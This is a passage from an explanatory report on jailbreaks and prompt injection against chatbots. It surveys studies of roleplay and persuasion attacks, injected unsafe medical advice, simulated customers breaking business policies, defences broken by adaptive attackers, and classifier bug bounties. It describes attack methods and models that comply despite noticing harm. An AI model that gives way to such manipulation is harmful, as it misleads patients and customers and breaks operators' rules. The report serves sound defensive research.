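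*Knowing-but-Doing* (Qin, Lian and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar gap in models' written reasoning. According to Chowdhury and colleagues, the paper reports that models under roleplay sometimes acknowledge a safety risk in that reasoning and comply anyway. Written reasoning is part of the model's output, whereas the internal measurements were taken before the model produced any. Both kinds of evidence indicate that noticing harm need not lead to refusal, which fits the hypothesis of competing objectives better than the idea that the model fails to understand. Time to reason doesn't help much either, at least in Qwen3. With reasoning switched on, its rate of harmful help under roleplay fell from 97.4% to 91.6% on AdvBench and stayed at about 89% on HarmBench.

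### The Wharton persuasion experiments

A story often contains social pressure as well, such as an order from a superior or an appeal from a relative. In *Call Me A Jerk* (2025), a study from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues tested that pressure separately, using the psychologist Robert Cialdini's seven principles of persuasion. In 28,000 conversations, they asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, either to insult the user or to explain how to make a regulated drug. The model complied in 72.0% of conversations that used a principle, compared with 33.3% of those that used a control prompt of similar length and tone.

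The follow-up, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), tested three commercial models that reason before they answer: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. All the requests concerned making one of six regulated substances. There were 500 conversations for each combination of model, substance, principle and prompt type, or 126,000 in total. Persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. Compliance rose in all 21 pairings of model and principle, and the rise was statistically significant in 19.

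Commitment, where the model had already answered an easier, related request, had the largest effect, raising compliance from 47% to 83%. Unity, an appeal to shared identity, raised it from 23% to 45%. Social proof, the suggestion that others do the same, raised it from 57% to 76%. Authority, the principle closest to a false claim of permission, added 10 percentage points. Scarcity, liking and reciprocity each added between 7 and 9 points.

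Meincke and colleagues warn against reading these numbers as a ranking, because much depends on the wording of each principle. The control prompts contained no deliberate persuasion and concerned the same substances, yet their average compliance ranged from 19% for liking to 57% for social proof, a 38-point spread that is larger than the effect of any of the seven principles. "People can jailbreak or bypass protections with basic persuasion techniques," Meincke told Penn Today in *How basic persuasion can bypass AI safeguards*. The data support this, but they also suggest that a user may get an answer just by happening to word the request differently.

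The researchers chose substances for which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied, so that persuasion could affect the results. The rates therefore do not estimate how often these models help people make drugs.

The effect was 16 points, much smaller than the nearly 39 points found in 2025. Meincke and colleagues point to the earlier study's older model and its easier request, the insult. But the insult can't be the main reason, because compliance with both earlier requests rose by almost the same amount. Security Boulevard's *GPT-4o-mini Falls for Psychological Manipulation* (2025) reports increases from 28.1% to 67.4% for the insult and from 38.5% to 76.5% for the drug. Greater resistance in the newer models is a more plausible explanation, though the substances and prompts had also changed. The reasoning models' reasoning sometimes mentioned that the user was flattering them,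 but as in the roleplay experiments, this didn't guarantee that they would refuse.

### Training a safe character into the model

A role might also help keep a model to its rules. In *Beyond Refusal Patterns*, Pang, Hao and colleagues (2026) tried to train a safe character into the model itself. They had a large model invent an honest, kind and capable person and answer about 600 questions from personality and values questionnaires as that person. They then turned the questions into everyday situations, such as getting to know new neighbours, so that the trained model would learn the character rather than the questionnaire format. They also added 240 jailbreak prompts with refusals in the same character.

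They trained six small models on this material. For comparison, they trained a second copy of each on an equal amount of text, made up of the same jailbreak prompts with ordinary refusals, plus general conversations. The table shows results for four of the models, with ordinary refusal training first and safe-role training second.

| Model | Attack success, DAN-style prompts | Attack success, forced opening | Harmless requests fully answered |
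|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 3.9% → 1.5% | 65.1% → 23.3% | 24.4% → 42.0% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 30.1% → 13.7% | 42.6% → 16.5% | 30.0% → 54.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 51.3% → 55.3% | 17.2% → 28.6% | 26.4% → 42.8% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 1.3% → 7.2% | 6.7% → 1.9% | 56.8% → 66.4% |

In the forced-opening test, the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply so that it seems to have agreed already. Someone typing into an ordinary chat window can't do this, but the test shows whether a model's safety depends on more than a habit of starting with a refusal. Ordinary refusal training apparently taught Gemma and Llama little more than that habit, and the safe character resisted the attack much better.

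Those two models had no safety training beforehand, but the two Qwen models in the table had already been through instruction and safety training, as any commercial chatbot has. Their results were mixed. Qwen2.5 came out more vulnerable than its comparison copy to both attacks. Qwen3 became more resistant to forced openings, but DAN-style prompts succeeded 7.2% of the time both before and after the extra training. Pang and colleagues suggest that the new character has to displace behaviour that earlier training has already established.

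The training took under five minutes on one graphics processor for a model of 4 billion parameters, and scores on nine tests of general ability hardly changed. The main drawback is false refusal. The harmless requests in the table contain words that sound dangerous, and even after safe-role training Llama fully answered barely half of them. The everyday situations raised the share of harmless requests that Gemma fully answered from 9.6% to 42.0%, although they also raised the average success rate of attacks on it from 0.7% to 1.8%.

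An operator can also assign a protective role in a prompt, without training the model. When Pang and colleagues tried this with their own character on one model, average attack success fell only from 37.2% to 33.0%, compared with 18.8% after training. *Simple Role Assignment is Extraordinarily Effective for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a far larger drop in unsafe outputs, from 81.4% to 3.6% for DeepSeek-V3 on a jailbreak benchmark. Its method gives the model a social role, such as mother or judge, then has critics with their own roles review the answer and send it back for improvement. Those repeated reviews may account for much of the difference, and they require extra computation for every reply.

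Further training can weaken a model's resistance to jailbreaks even when the training material is harmless. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained models further on subjects such as school mathematics and legal reasoning, then tried five jailbreaks on them, including DAN and a roleplay attack. With standard methods, the models became easier to jailbreak as training went on. After 800,000 tokens of mathematics, a method that contrasts safe with unsafe answers held attack success on Llama-3.1-8B to 8.7%, but the model solved only 60.0% of the problems. Another method, which puts explicit requests for bad behaviour into some of the training prompts, reached 73.5% accuracy with attack success of 9.3%. The choice of method mattered less when results were averaged over all amounts of training. Average attack success across the six methods ranged from 6.8% to 11.5%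 on mathematics, and the methods were practically indistinguishable on the other three subjects. A pharmacy that trains a rented model on its own leaflets should still test its guardrails again afterwards.

Safety training can also make models worse at legitimate fiction. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) tested how well models play characters of different moral types and found them consistently worse at playing villains, especially deceitful, manipulative or selfish ones. The paper attributes this to a conflict with safety training. Giving a model a permanently kind character could well weaken its villains further, though Pang and colleagues did not test such a model's fiction.

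### How far the results apply to commercial chatbots

The roleplay and training experiments mostly used small models with no other protection. A commercial chatbot may also have safeguard classifiers and a company that closes the accounts of persistent attackers. Chowdhury and colleagues did not attack any deployed service, so a framing that defeats Llama-3.1-8B nine times in ten may not work at all against a commercial product. Their results could also understate the risk, because their framings were fixed in advance, whereas a real user whose story fails can change it and try again.

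The Wharton experiments used the smaller commercial models in each company's range, and a pooled average is a poor guide to any single company's models. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues asked models directly to write persuasive material on subjects such as radicalisation. Recent GPT and Claude models almost never complied on extreme topics, an improvement on earlier versions, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request. The study did not test roleplay, but its results suggest that findings for one company's models may not apply to another's, or to newer models from the same company.

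All these experiments also use requests that a developer would want any model to refuse or at least treat with caution. They offer little evidence about operators' rules, such as the pharmacy's ban on dosing advice, because the requests those rules cover are usually harmless.

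## Experiments on prompt injection against an operator's rules

Refusal training does little to enforce an operator's rules, because most of them forbid things that would be harmless elsewhere. The rules depend on a few lines of text that the model reads at the start of each conversation, and its training has mostly taught it to grant the requests they forbid.

A breach is also hard to spot because it looks like good service. In *Pluralistic Behavior Suite*, Varshney, Sreedhar and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 300 policies for businesses in 30 industries, then gave six models requests that the policies forbade. When the models had not seen the policy, between 38% and 65% of their answers broke it outright or came close. A standard moderation model, which checks for content such as violence and abuse, flagged at most 0.4% of the answers.

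An operator also cannot assume that a model will follow the system prompt over a customer's instructions. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight models on conflicts between system prompts and user instructions about format, wording and style. Some models tended to follow the system prompt, some tended to follow the user, and for others the source of the instruction made no difference. The results might differ for conflicts over safety.

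### When the customer simply asks

Experiments have produced very different estimates of how often a model breaks a written policy when users don't try to trick it. With the policy in the system prompt, Varshney and colleagues found clear violations in only 0.2% to 3.9% of answers. In *Compass*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) invented eight organisations, including a healthcare company whose bot must not diagnose, prescribe or adjust doses. The seven models they tested correctly refused only 13% to 40% of plain forbidden requests. For the healthcare company, GPT-5 correctly refused less than 2%.

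Scoring probably explains much of the gap. Varshney and colleagues counted only explicit violations. Choi and colleagues required an explicit refusal as well as compliance with the policy, so a vague but harmless answer could fail. They also ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. But scoring can't explain the whole gap, because when Choi and colleagues examined failures on disguised requests, commercial models had usually refused and then supplied the forbidden content anyway, while open models had mostly answered without refusing.

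Real questions also often involve several rules at once. In *Beyond Single-Policy*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined 1,000 cases from live chatbots and found that 47.6% involved more than one policy. They then wrote 900 such questions for 30 invented companies. Five models made errors on 2% to 4% of questions when each rule came up alone, but on 16% to 49% when the rules came up together. The average error rate across nine models was 33.1%.

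Liu and colleagues counted both missing and forbidden content as errors, so their test also covers duties to inform customers or refer them elsewhere. GPT-5.5 had the lowest error rate, 15.9%, but it failed on 22.0% of the questions that required a handover to another service, such as a pharmacist. Seven of the nine models had the most trouble with rules that required them to ask for something before answering. In a small test of three live municipal chatbots, 44 of 90 answers were wrong. Nobody was attacking any of these bots, so breaches in an operator's logs are not necessarily the result of an attack.

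### Injected medical advice

*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, *JAMA Network Open*, 2025) tested whether injected text could make a chatbot recommend unsafe treatment. The researchers wrote 12 scenarios, ranging from ginseng for high blood pressure to thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, for nausea in pregnancy. In the third of each dialogue's six turns, the patient asked for treatment, and a program added hidden text to the patient's message. This text either adapted the unsafe recommendation to the patient's circumstances or supported it with fabricated medical evidence.

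The researchers ran every scenario six times on each of three small commercial models, three times with the injection and three times without it, which made 216 dialogues. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite gave the unsafe recommendation in all 36 of their injected dialogues, and Claude 3 Haiku gave it in 30 of 36. The overall rate was 94.4% with the injection and 3.7% without it. Two turns later, after the patient had asked about safety, the models still held to the unsafe recommendation in 69.4% of the injected dialogues. Claude 3 Haiku did so in 14 of its 36, and the other two models in 30 and 31.

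Lee and colleagues then tried the thalidomide scenario on three flagship models, with the injection in the first message. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended the drug in all five dialogues, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in four of five. This shows that the attack can work on stronger models, but five dialogues per model are too few to show how often, since an attack that works half the time would still succeed in all five once in every 32 such tests.

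The main experiment has limits too. Its 108 injected dialogues are repeats of 12 scripts, with no real patient who might become suspicious and no clinician who might step in. The attack imitates malicious software in the patient's browser, which could presumably change the answer on the screen without involving the model. Lee and colleagues reply that similar text could arrive through plug-ins or retrieved documents, where this objection is weaker. They also measured unsafe advice rather than breaches of an operator's written policy. Their patient is the attacker's victim, unlike the parent who tries to get around the pharmacy bot's rule by pressing it for a dose.

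### Simulated customers against a written policy

In other experiments, the customer is the attacker. Varshney and colleagues tested their 300 policies with an automated attacker. *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2025) tested customer-service bots for an airline and a shop. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also used a shop, and *FraudBench* (Pai and Xian, 2026) used a bank. In all but the Varshney experiment, the bots could also take actions, such as cancelling a booking or moving money.

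| Experiment | Policy | Simulated attacker | What counts as failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varshney and colleagues | 1,100 rules from 300 business policies | Tries five strategies per rule, with up to seven turns each, and adapts to replies | An explicit breach under any of the five strategies | 25.1% (GPT-4o) to 84.4% (Qwen3-8B) |
| Nakash and colleagues, airline | Booking and cancellation rules | Knows the policy and plans what to claim and what to leave out | The bot takes the forbidden action | 53.8% (DeepSeek-V3) to 80.0% (Qwen2.5) |
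| Nakash and colleagues, shop | Verify customers before sensitive actions | Same as for the airline | The bot acts without verification | 2.5% (GPT-4o) to 31.7% (Qwen2.5) |
| Hashemi Rad and colleagues | A shop's rules on orders, refunds and accounts | Cannot see the policy; has a cover story and changes tactics | A forbidden action, or failure to reach the permitted outcome | 28.2% (Claude Opus 4.8) to 48.4% (Mistral Large 3) |
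| Pai and Xian | A bank's 698 internal documents | Poses as a customer and exploits identity, authority or trust | Any of the task's safety requirements unmet | 35.5% (Gemini 3.6 Flash) to 50.5% (gpt-oss-120b) |

The failure rates are not comparable. GPT-4o's 25.1% is the share of rules that at least one of five strategies broke, so the average success rate per strategy could be anywhere from 5% to 25%. Hashemi Rad and colleagues also count it as a failure when a bot resists the attack but then refuses the legitimate request that follows, so their figures overstate actual breaches. Pai and Xian may fail a bot that stops a fraud but gives the wrong reason when it passes the case to a human, but they graded only what the transcript showed and warn that this can miss an unsafe action.

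Lengthening the conversation alone rarely made models fail. When Varshney and colleagues asked a few permitted questions before the forbidden one, no model failed more than 7.9% of the time. The high failure rates came from attackers who planned ahead and adapted, and roleplay was among their most effective strategies against GPT-4o.

The standard DAN jailbreak succeeded in 35.0% of attempts against the airline's bot on GPT-4o, compared with 42.5% for a simulated customer with no strategy. The attacker who knew the policy succeeded in 70.0%, largely by making false claims, leaving out disqualifying facts and persisting. If the bot accepts a traveller's false claim to have bought insurance, it can cancel the ticket without detecting that this breaks the rules.

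Nakash and colleagues reminded the bots of the relevant rules before every reply. Attackers then succeeded less often on a single attempt, but with four attempts they still succeeded at least once in over 80% of cases.

Keeping the policy secret gives little protection either. The attackers in Hashemi Rad and colleagues' experiment never saw it, and *AI Insights* advises against defences that rely on secret knowledge. The average failure rate rose from 39.3% to 56.3% when the attackers first completed an unrelated, legitimate task in the same conversation. Sending the whole policy again before the attack made no real difference to the two models the researchers tried it on.

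In Pai and Xian's bank tests, the models' success varied with the kind of rule. The four models protected customer data in five to eight of nine tasks and withstood prompt injection in six to eight, but stopped only one or two of nine attempts to launder money through an account. Gemini 3.6 Flash stopped 64.5% of all attacks when given the right policy documents, but 51.0% when it had to find them itself. The results are preliminary, since each task was run only once, and Pai and Xian work for LeanMCP, whose software carried the tests' traffic.

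Two further studies cover personal data and regulated advice, but they do not test an operator's written policy in the same way. In *Beyond Jailbreaking* (2025), an automated attacker questioned bots that held private information, and the chance of a leak on any one turn peaked after 10 to 20 exchanges. Tests that stop after seven turns may therefore miss the point at which a leak is most likely. *Learning to Conceal Risk* (2025) reports average success rates of 93% to 95% in getting nine models to produce financial content that violates regulations. Those rates reflect the models' built-in limits on financial content, and a bank would normally add its own instructions.

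It is unclear how well simulated customers represent real ones. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) describes standard simulated users as overly cooperative, and *Lost in Simulation* (2026) calls them unreliable proxies for people. A well-guarded model may also refuse to play a hostile customer. Hashemi Rad and colleagues had to discard some runs because of this, and Pai and Xian chose the small GPT-5.4 Nano to play their fraudster because models with more safety training often refused. A determined human might be a more effective attacker than the simulated ones in either study.

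### Training a model to rank its instructions

In 2024, Wallace and colleagues proposed training models on an instruction hierarchy, which should make a model put the dosing rule above a customer's order to ignore it. The two OpenAI models in Varshney and colleagues' experiment had received such training. They were among the more resistant models, but a persistent attacker still got one to break 25.1% of its rules and the other 37.6%.

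Guo and colleagues report the most detailed recent gains. They trained GPT-5 Mini on simple rules that a short program can check, such as keeping a PIN secret, not naming competitors or including a disclaimer. During training, a second model repeatedly rewrote the user's message to try to make GPT-5 Mini break the rule. Some tasks instead trained the model to reveal a password that the system prompt said was not confidential, and counted a refusal as failure. Without those tasks, the model's helpfulness score on sensitive requests was 61%, compared with 77% with them.

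After the training, the average score on 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. The pharmacy would care most about conflicts between a business's instructions and a user's, where the score rose from 83% to 95%. Guo and colleagues also paid 127 people to attack the models, with a bounty for success. These attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks before the training and 11.7% after it, although they made more attempts per task against the trained model. Having a second model check the replies reduced the success rate to 7.1%.

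Persistent people still got the model to break the rule on more than one task in nine. An automated attacker that trained against the finished model also kept improving. The model's score on conflicts between OpenAI's instructions and a business's stayed at 86%, and a measure of how well users like its answers fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

It is also uncertain how far training on checkable rules carries over to the dosing rule. A program can tell whether a reply contains a PIN, but not whether a fictional pharmacist's speech amounts to advice. Some evidence suggests that the training does carry over. When Guo and colleagues put a written safety policy in the system prompt, unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%, although the training had included no such policies. Choi and colleagues trained a model on seven of their invented organisations and tested it on the eighth, a telecoms company. The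 share of disguised forbidden requests that it correctly refused rose from 0% to about 60%.

*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) adds a kind of conflict neglected in earlier training. The system prompt instructs the model to process the user's message, for instance by encoding it, while the user's message instructs the model to do something to the system prompt instead. This closely resembles the translation trick Riley Goodside demonstrated in 2022. Training on such cases improved obedience to the system prompt and left general ability about the same.

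Ranking instructions offers little help against lies, however. The traveller who invents an insurance policy is making a false claim, not giving the bot an order that conflicts with the airline's rules, so the bot needs a way to check the claim.

### An identity check outside the model

Suppose the pharmacy lets its bot look up prescriptions. The system prompt could tell the bot to ask for a name and date of birth and open the record only if they match the file. This leaves the model to decide whether they match, and Nakash and colleagues' attackers got a model to break much the same rule in the shop.

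Or the pharmacy could have customers log in through its website. The server then ties the conversation to one account, and the lookup tool doesn't let the model specify another. Suppose a stranger claims to be the pharmacy's technician and says a neighbour has agreed to share her records. Even if the injection succeeds completely and the bot calls the lookup tool, the server returns only the stranger's own prescriptions, or nothing if the stranger hasn't logged in. The bot can't reveal the neighbour's records because it never receives them.

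This protection also remains when the model changes, because the server's check stays the same. *AI Insights* warns that safeguards are rarely fully transferable between models or versions, so the pharmacy would have to retest a rule in the system prompt after every upgrade.

*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) reports an experiment that supports server-side checks. In a simulated shop where two customers matched the same search, bots changed the wrong customer's account and leaked that customer's data. A partly masked list of matches still gave away the other customer's street. When the tool took the street from the user and checked it on the server, neither harm could occur as long as the user was truthful. An impostor who knows the street would still get through, so a real shop needs a proper login.

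A login establishes who the customer is, but not everything they may do, or as Pai and Xian put it, "authentication is not authorization". A patient may be allowed to read a prescription but not to change it, and the server has to enforce that limit separately.

Some rules are also hard to express in software. Hashemi Rad and colleagues tested coded checks that could block a bot's actions, and the average failure rate fell only from 39.3% to 30.9%. The checks could consult the shop's database but not the conversation, so they missed violations that were evident only from what the customer had said. A language model that read the whole conversation before approving each action did only slightly better, at 29.9%, and preserved legitimate service less well.

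The login does not stop an indirect injection from misusing the patient's access. If a logged-in patient asks about a medicine and the bot reads a web page with hidden instructions, the server will still release the patient's records to the bot, because the session is genuine. The pharmacy would also need to control where the records can go, for example by giving the bot no tool that can send them outside the chat.

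## Tests of defences against fixed and adaptive attackers

A login can stop a pharmacy's chatbot from opening someone else's records, but the pharmacy needs another control to stop it from naming a dose. It might buy a filter that the vendor says blocks 99% of known attacks. The value of that figure depends largely on whether the attackers in the test could adapt to the filter.

In a fixed test, an evaluator runs a list of previously collected attacks and counts the successes. This takes little effort, is easy to repeat, and can show whether an update has made an old attack work again. But people wrote those attacks against older systems, and the defence's builders may have trained it on the same ones. In an adaptive test, the attacker targets the specific defence and changes the attack when an attempt fails. If the pharmacy's filter has learned to recognise 1,000 phrasings of the dosing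 question, it could score perfectly on a list of those phrasings and still miss the one that the feverish child's parent uses on the third attempt.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue that most evaluations of language-model defences use either fixed lists of attacks or automated attacks too weak to tell us much. They consider this worse than the practice a decade ago in image-recognition research, where variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke defences published at leading conferences. Computer security researchers customarily apply a stricter standard by assuming that the attacker knows the design and has plenty of computing power. By that standard, one reliable attack is enough to show that a defence is not robust, and withstanding a particular attack does not prove its robustness.

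### Twelve published defences

Nasr and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, applied this standard to 12 published defences. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them.

Three of the defences add text to the model's instructions. Spotlighting marks the trusted passages, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after any untrusted text, and RPO searches automatically for a protective wording. Three more train the model on examples of attacks, and four are filters that label text as safe or unsafe. The last two rely on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know. Data Sentinel, for instance, asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and treats the text as hostile if the model fails.

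| Defence | Kind | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Added instructions | Above 95% each |
| RPO | Added instructions | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training on attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Training on attacks | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Training on attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter | Above 90% each |
| PIGuard | Filter | 71% |
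| Data Sentinel | Secret knowledge | Every case tested |
| MELON | Secret knowledge | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Fixed attacks had succeeded far less often. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for AI agents, they succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% success rate against their defence. The adaptive figures come from the same tasks.

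The success rates for fixed and adaptive attacks measure slightly different things. A fixed attack gets one try, whereas one of the automated attackers got five per session, with only the best counting, and ran many sessions. The 98% rate therefore means that the attacker eventually succeeded against nearly every target. A person typing a single message would do much worse. The attackers who beat the filters also received the filter's confidence score after each try, which a customer in a chat window would not normally see. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that they tested whether the defences could be broken at all, not how hard it was. They checked the successful attacks by hand because automated graders can be fooled. They also warn against ranking the defences by these numbers, since the test tasks differed.

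They also held a public contest with 40 challenges, more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The participants beat every challenge. On a subset chosen for comparison, fixed attacks succeeded in none of the scenarios, the automated search in 69% and the participants as a group in all of them. A scenario counted as beaten even if most of the participants who tried it failed, so the group's result is good evidence that every scenario could be beaten but not of how often an ordinary person would succeed.

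For an operator, the results are less discouraging than they look in the table. Nasr and colleagues still think filters are worth having because they stop unsophisticated attackers, and most of the pharmacy's difficult customers are presumably unsophisticated. But the pharmacy can't read the vendor's 99% as the chance of stopping somebody who keeps trying. Adding more filters won't necessarily help either, since the attacks also got past several filters used together.

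### Classifiers built from a written list

The filters in that study were mostly small models trained on ordinary prompts and known attacks. Anthropic builds its safeguard classifiers differently and has paid people to attack them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version of these classifiers.

The process starts with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the chatbot may and may not discuss. The list for chemical weapons permits explaining school chemistry and naming common medicines, and forbids help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training then writes requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Software translates and paraphrases these examples and wraps some of them in known jailbreaks, and another model generates new attacks. Anthropic adds a large pool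 of harmless conversations and uses all this data to train two classifiers. One checks the user's input, and the other scores the reply after every token and can stop it partway through.

The permitted items on the list matter as much as the forbidden ones. If the pharmacy built such a classifier with only "advising a customer how much to take" on its list, the classifier might learn to block any sentence that mentions tablets. Listing "quoting the leaflet" and "explaining what a medicine is for" as permitted would supply examples of text it should allow. If the law changed, the pharmacy could edit the list and generate new training data.

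Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype classifier system guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and about 183 actively took part. Their task was to find a universal jailbreak, a single approach that would get the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on it (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). No jailbreak in their 113 reports got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives. Nine reports met that standard on more than six questions, though many of those answers were probably less useful than their scores imply, because participants had learned to get high scores from the automated grader with long or vaguely related replies. One apparently universal jailbreak turned out to exploit a software error that let through up to 128 tokens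 after the classifier had triggered.

But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which was too much for a commercial product. Anthropic therefore built an improved version with a longer list of permitted subjects. In an automated test on chemical weapons, jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against the model alone and less than 5% of the time with the classifiers. Refusals of real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in the sample of 5,000, and the system needed 23.7% more computation.

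These two results come from different systems. The one that withstood thousands of hours of human attack refused 44% of traffic, while the one with a tolerable refusal rate had faced only a prepared set of attacks. That set included novel attacks and some aimed at classifiers, but none could be revised after it failed. The low refusal rate also depends on the narrow subject. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the full list of weapons, the system refused about 1.74% of traffic.

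### What later attackers found

Human attackers eventually got past the defence. Cunningham and colleagues report further contests against a system of the same two-classifier design and against three successors. Attackers now had to get eight questions answered, and an approach counted as a high-risk flaw if it got the system to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

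| System | Attempts | High-risk flaws | Computing cost, old design = 100 | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate classifiers (old design) | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads prompt and reply together | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first, stronger one if needed | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Internal probe first, stronger check if needed | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

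Four of the 13 flaws in the old design were universal jailbreaks, which worked by scattering the request or disguising the reply. Their finders estimated that each took 27 hours on average. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two such disguises to a difficult science exam, Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. An attacker who uses such a disguise to get past the classifier may therefore get a noticeably worse answer, though the gap between the two scores suggests that a better disguise could lower the quality less.

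Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk flaw, which took 30 hours to find and was not universal. Cunningham and colleagues call this the strongest robustness of any system they tested. The raw rates support that, but one flaw is very little evidence. If the final system were no better than the old design, 198,000 attempts should have turned up about 3.7 flaws, and there would be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The difference from the single-classifier system could easily be due to chance. These comparisons treat flaws as independent random events, which is generous, since one attacker's discovery often leads to the next. Anthropic also changed the questions, the bounties and the guarded models between some of the contests.

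No participant in the third system's contest found a universal jailbreak, but experts working outside the contest did, with substantial effort and automated tools. When testers find no jailbreak, the result shows only that those people didn't find one in the time they spent.

The fall in cost is better supported. If the old design added about 23.7% to computing costs, as in the 2025 paper, then 3.5% of that is 0.8%, close to Anthropic's figure of about 1%. Earlier versions were a significant expense. In an essay quoted in Observer's *Dario Amodei Warns of A.I.'s Direst Risks* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive put the classifiers at close to 5% of the total cost of running some models.

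Refusals have fallen too. In a month-long trial monitoring real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the final system flagged 0.05% of queries, or one in 2,000. Some of those queries will have been dangerous, so the rate of false refusal is lower. But Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers refused chemistry questions more often than others, and Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe on its own flagged harmless science more often than the separate classifiers did. A pharmacy should expect more than one false alarm in 2,000 queries, because its customers often ask about chemicals.

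### Instructions and examples in the system prompt

Most operators will never train a classifier, but they can easily add a few protective lines to the system prompt, and they often add a sample exchange to show what they want. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* that such examples can help or hurt the defence, depending on the content of the protective lines.

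Researchers compared prompts that give the model an identity, such as a safe assistant, with prompts that set it a task, such as producing safe replies. They tested both kinds, with and without examples, against six well-known jailbreaks on several models, including Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama. Adding examples to an identity prompt raised the share of safe answers by 2.0 percentage points on average and by about 4.5 at most. Adding them to a task prompt lowered it by 6.6 points on average and by 21.2 at worst.

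Their explanation has two parts. The first is the Bayesian picture that Wolf and colleagues used to explain jailbreaks, turned to the defender's advantage: each safe reply in the examples adds weight to the safe character that the prompt has already named. The second part concerns attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it produces the next one. Attention is limited, and Wang and colleagues argue that the share going to an instruction of length L₀ shrinks roughly as

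L₀ / (L₀ + L)

where L is the length of the examples. If the pharmacy followed a 50-token instruction with 450 tokens of sample conversations, the instruction's share would fall to about a tenth of what it was.

This is plausible but doesn't quite explain the difference. Examples also take attention away from an identity prompt, and safe examples ought to favour a safe character whichever prompt comes before them. The theory works only if one effect is stronger in the first case and the other is stronger in the second, which is more an assumption than a derived result. The measurements are more useful. They suggest that an operator who adds sample refusals should write the system prompt as a description of who the bot is, and should test it with and without the samples.

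Even so, a gain of two points against six familiar jailbreaks is small compared with the results of Nasr and colleagues, whose adaptive attackers got through prompt-based defences more than 95% of the time. They found no measurable difference between the attacks that worked on models with such defences and those that worked on models without them. Wang and colleagues tested general safety requests, so it is not yet clear whether their results would hold for a rule like the pharmacy's.

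### An attempt to make refusal less fragile

In many models, the refusals learned in training depend mostly on a few thousand neurons, the network's basic computing units. Someone with a copy of the model can switch these neurons off with almost no loss to its other abilities, and no prompt can fix this weakness. It mainly concerns open models, because a customer in a chat window has no access to the neurons.

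Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, try to spread refusal behaviour across more of the model. They first find the neurons that react most differently to harmful requests and to harmless ones with nearly the same wording. Then they switch these neurons off in stages, starting with the most important, while training the model to prefer refusals to harmful answers. By the end, all the original safety neurons are off, so any remaining refusals must come from other parts of the model. They work in stages because switching off all these neurons at once damages the model generally and leaves too little safe behaviour for the training to build on.

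They tested the method on four models from Google, Meta and Alibaba. Attackers had minimal success against the trained models, even when they removed three times as many neurons as it took to break the originals. More surprisingly, the trained models also resisted a range of ordinary jailbreaks not used in training. The success rate of some attacks fell by up to 90%, and the models' general ability barely changed.

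This result is encouraging and suggests that concentrated refusal may be one reason roleplay and similar disguises work. But "up to 90%" describes the best cases, and the tests used existing attack methods, so nobody yet knows how the repaired models would fare against an attack designed for them. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko also leave out attackers who retrain the model, although anyone who can switch off neurons in a downloaded model can usually retrain it too.

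### The cost of strictness

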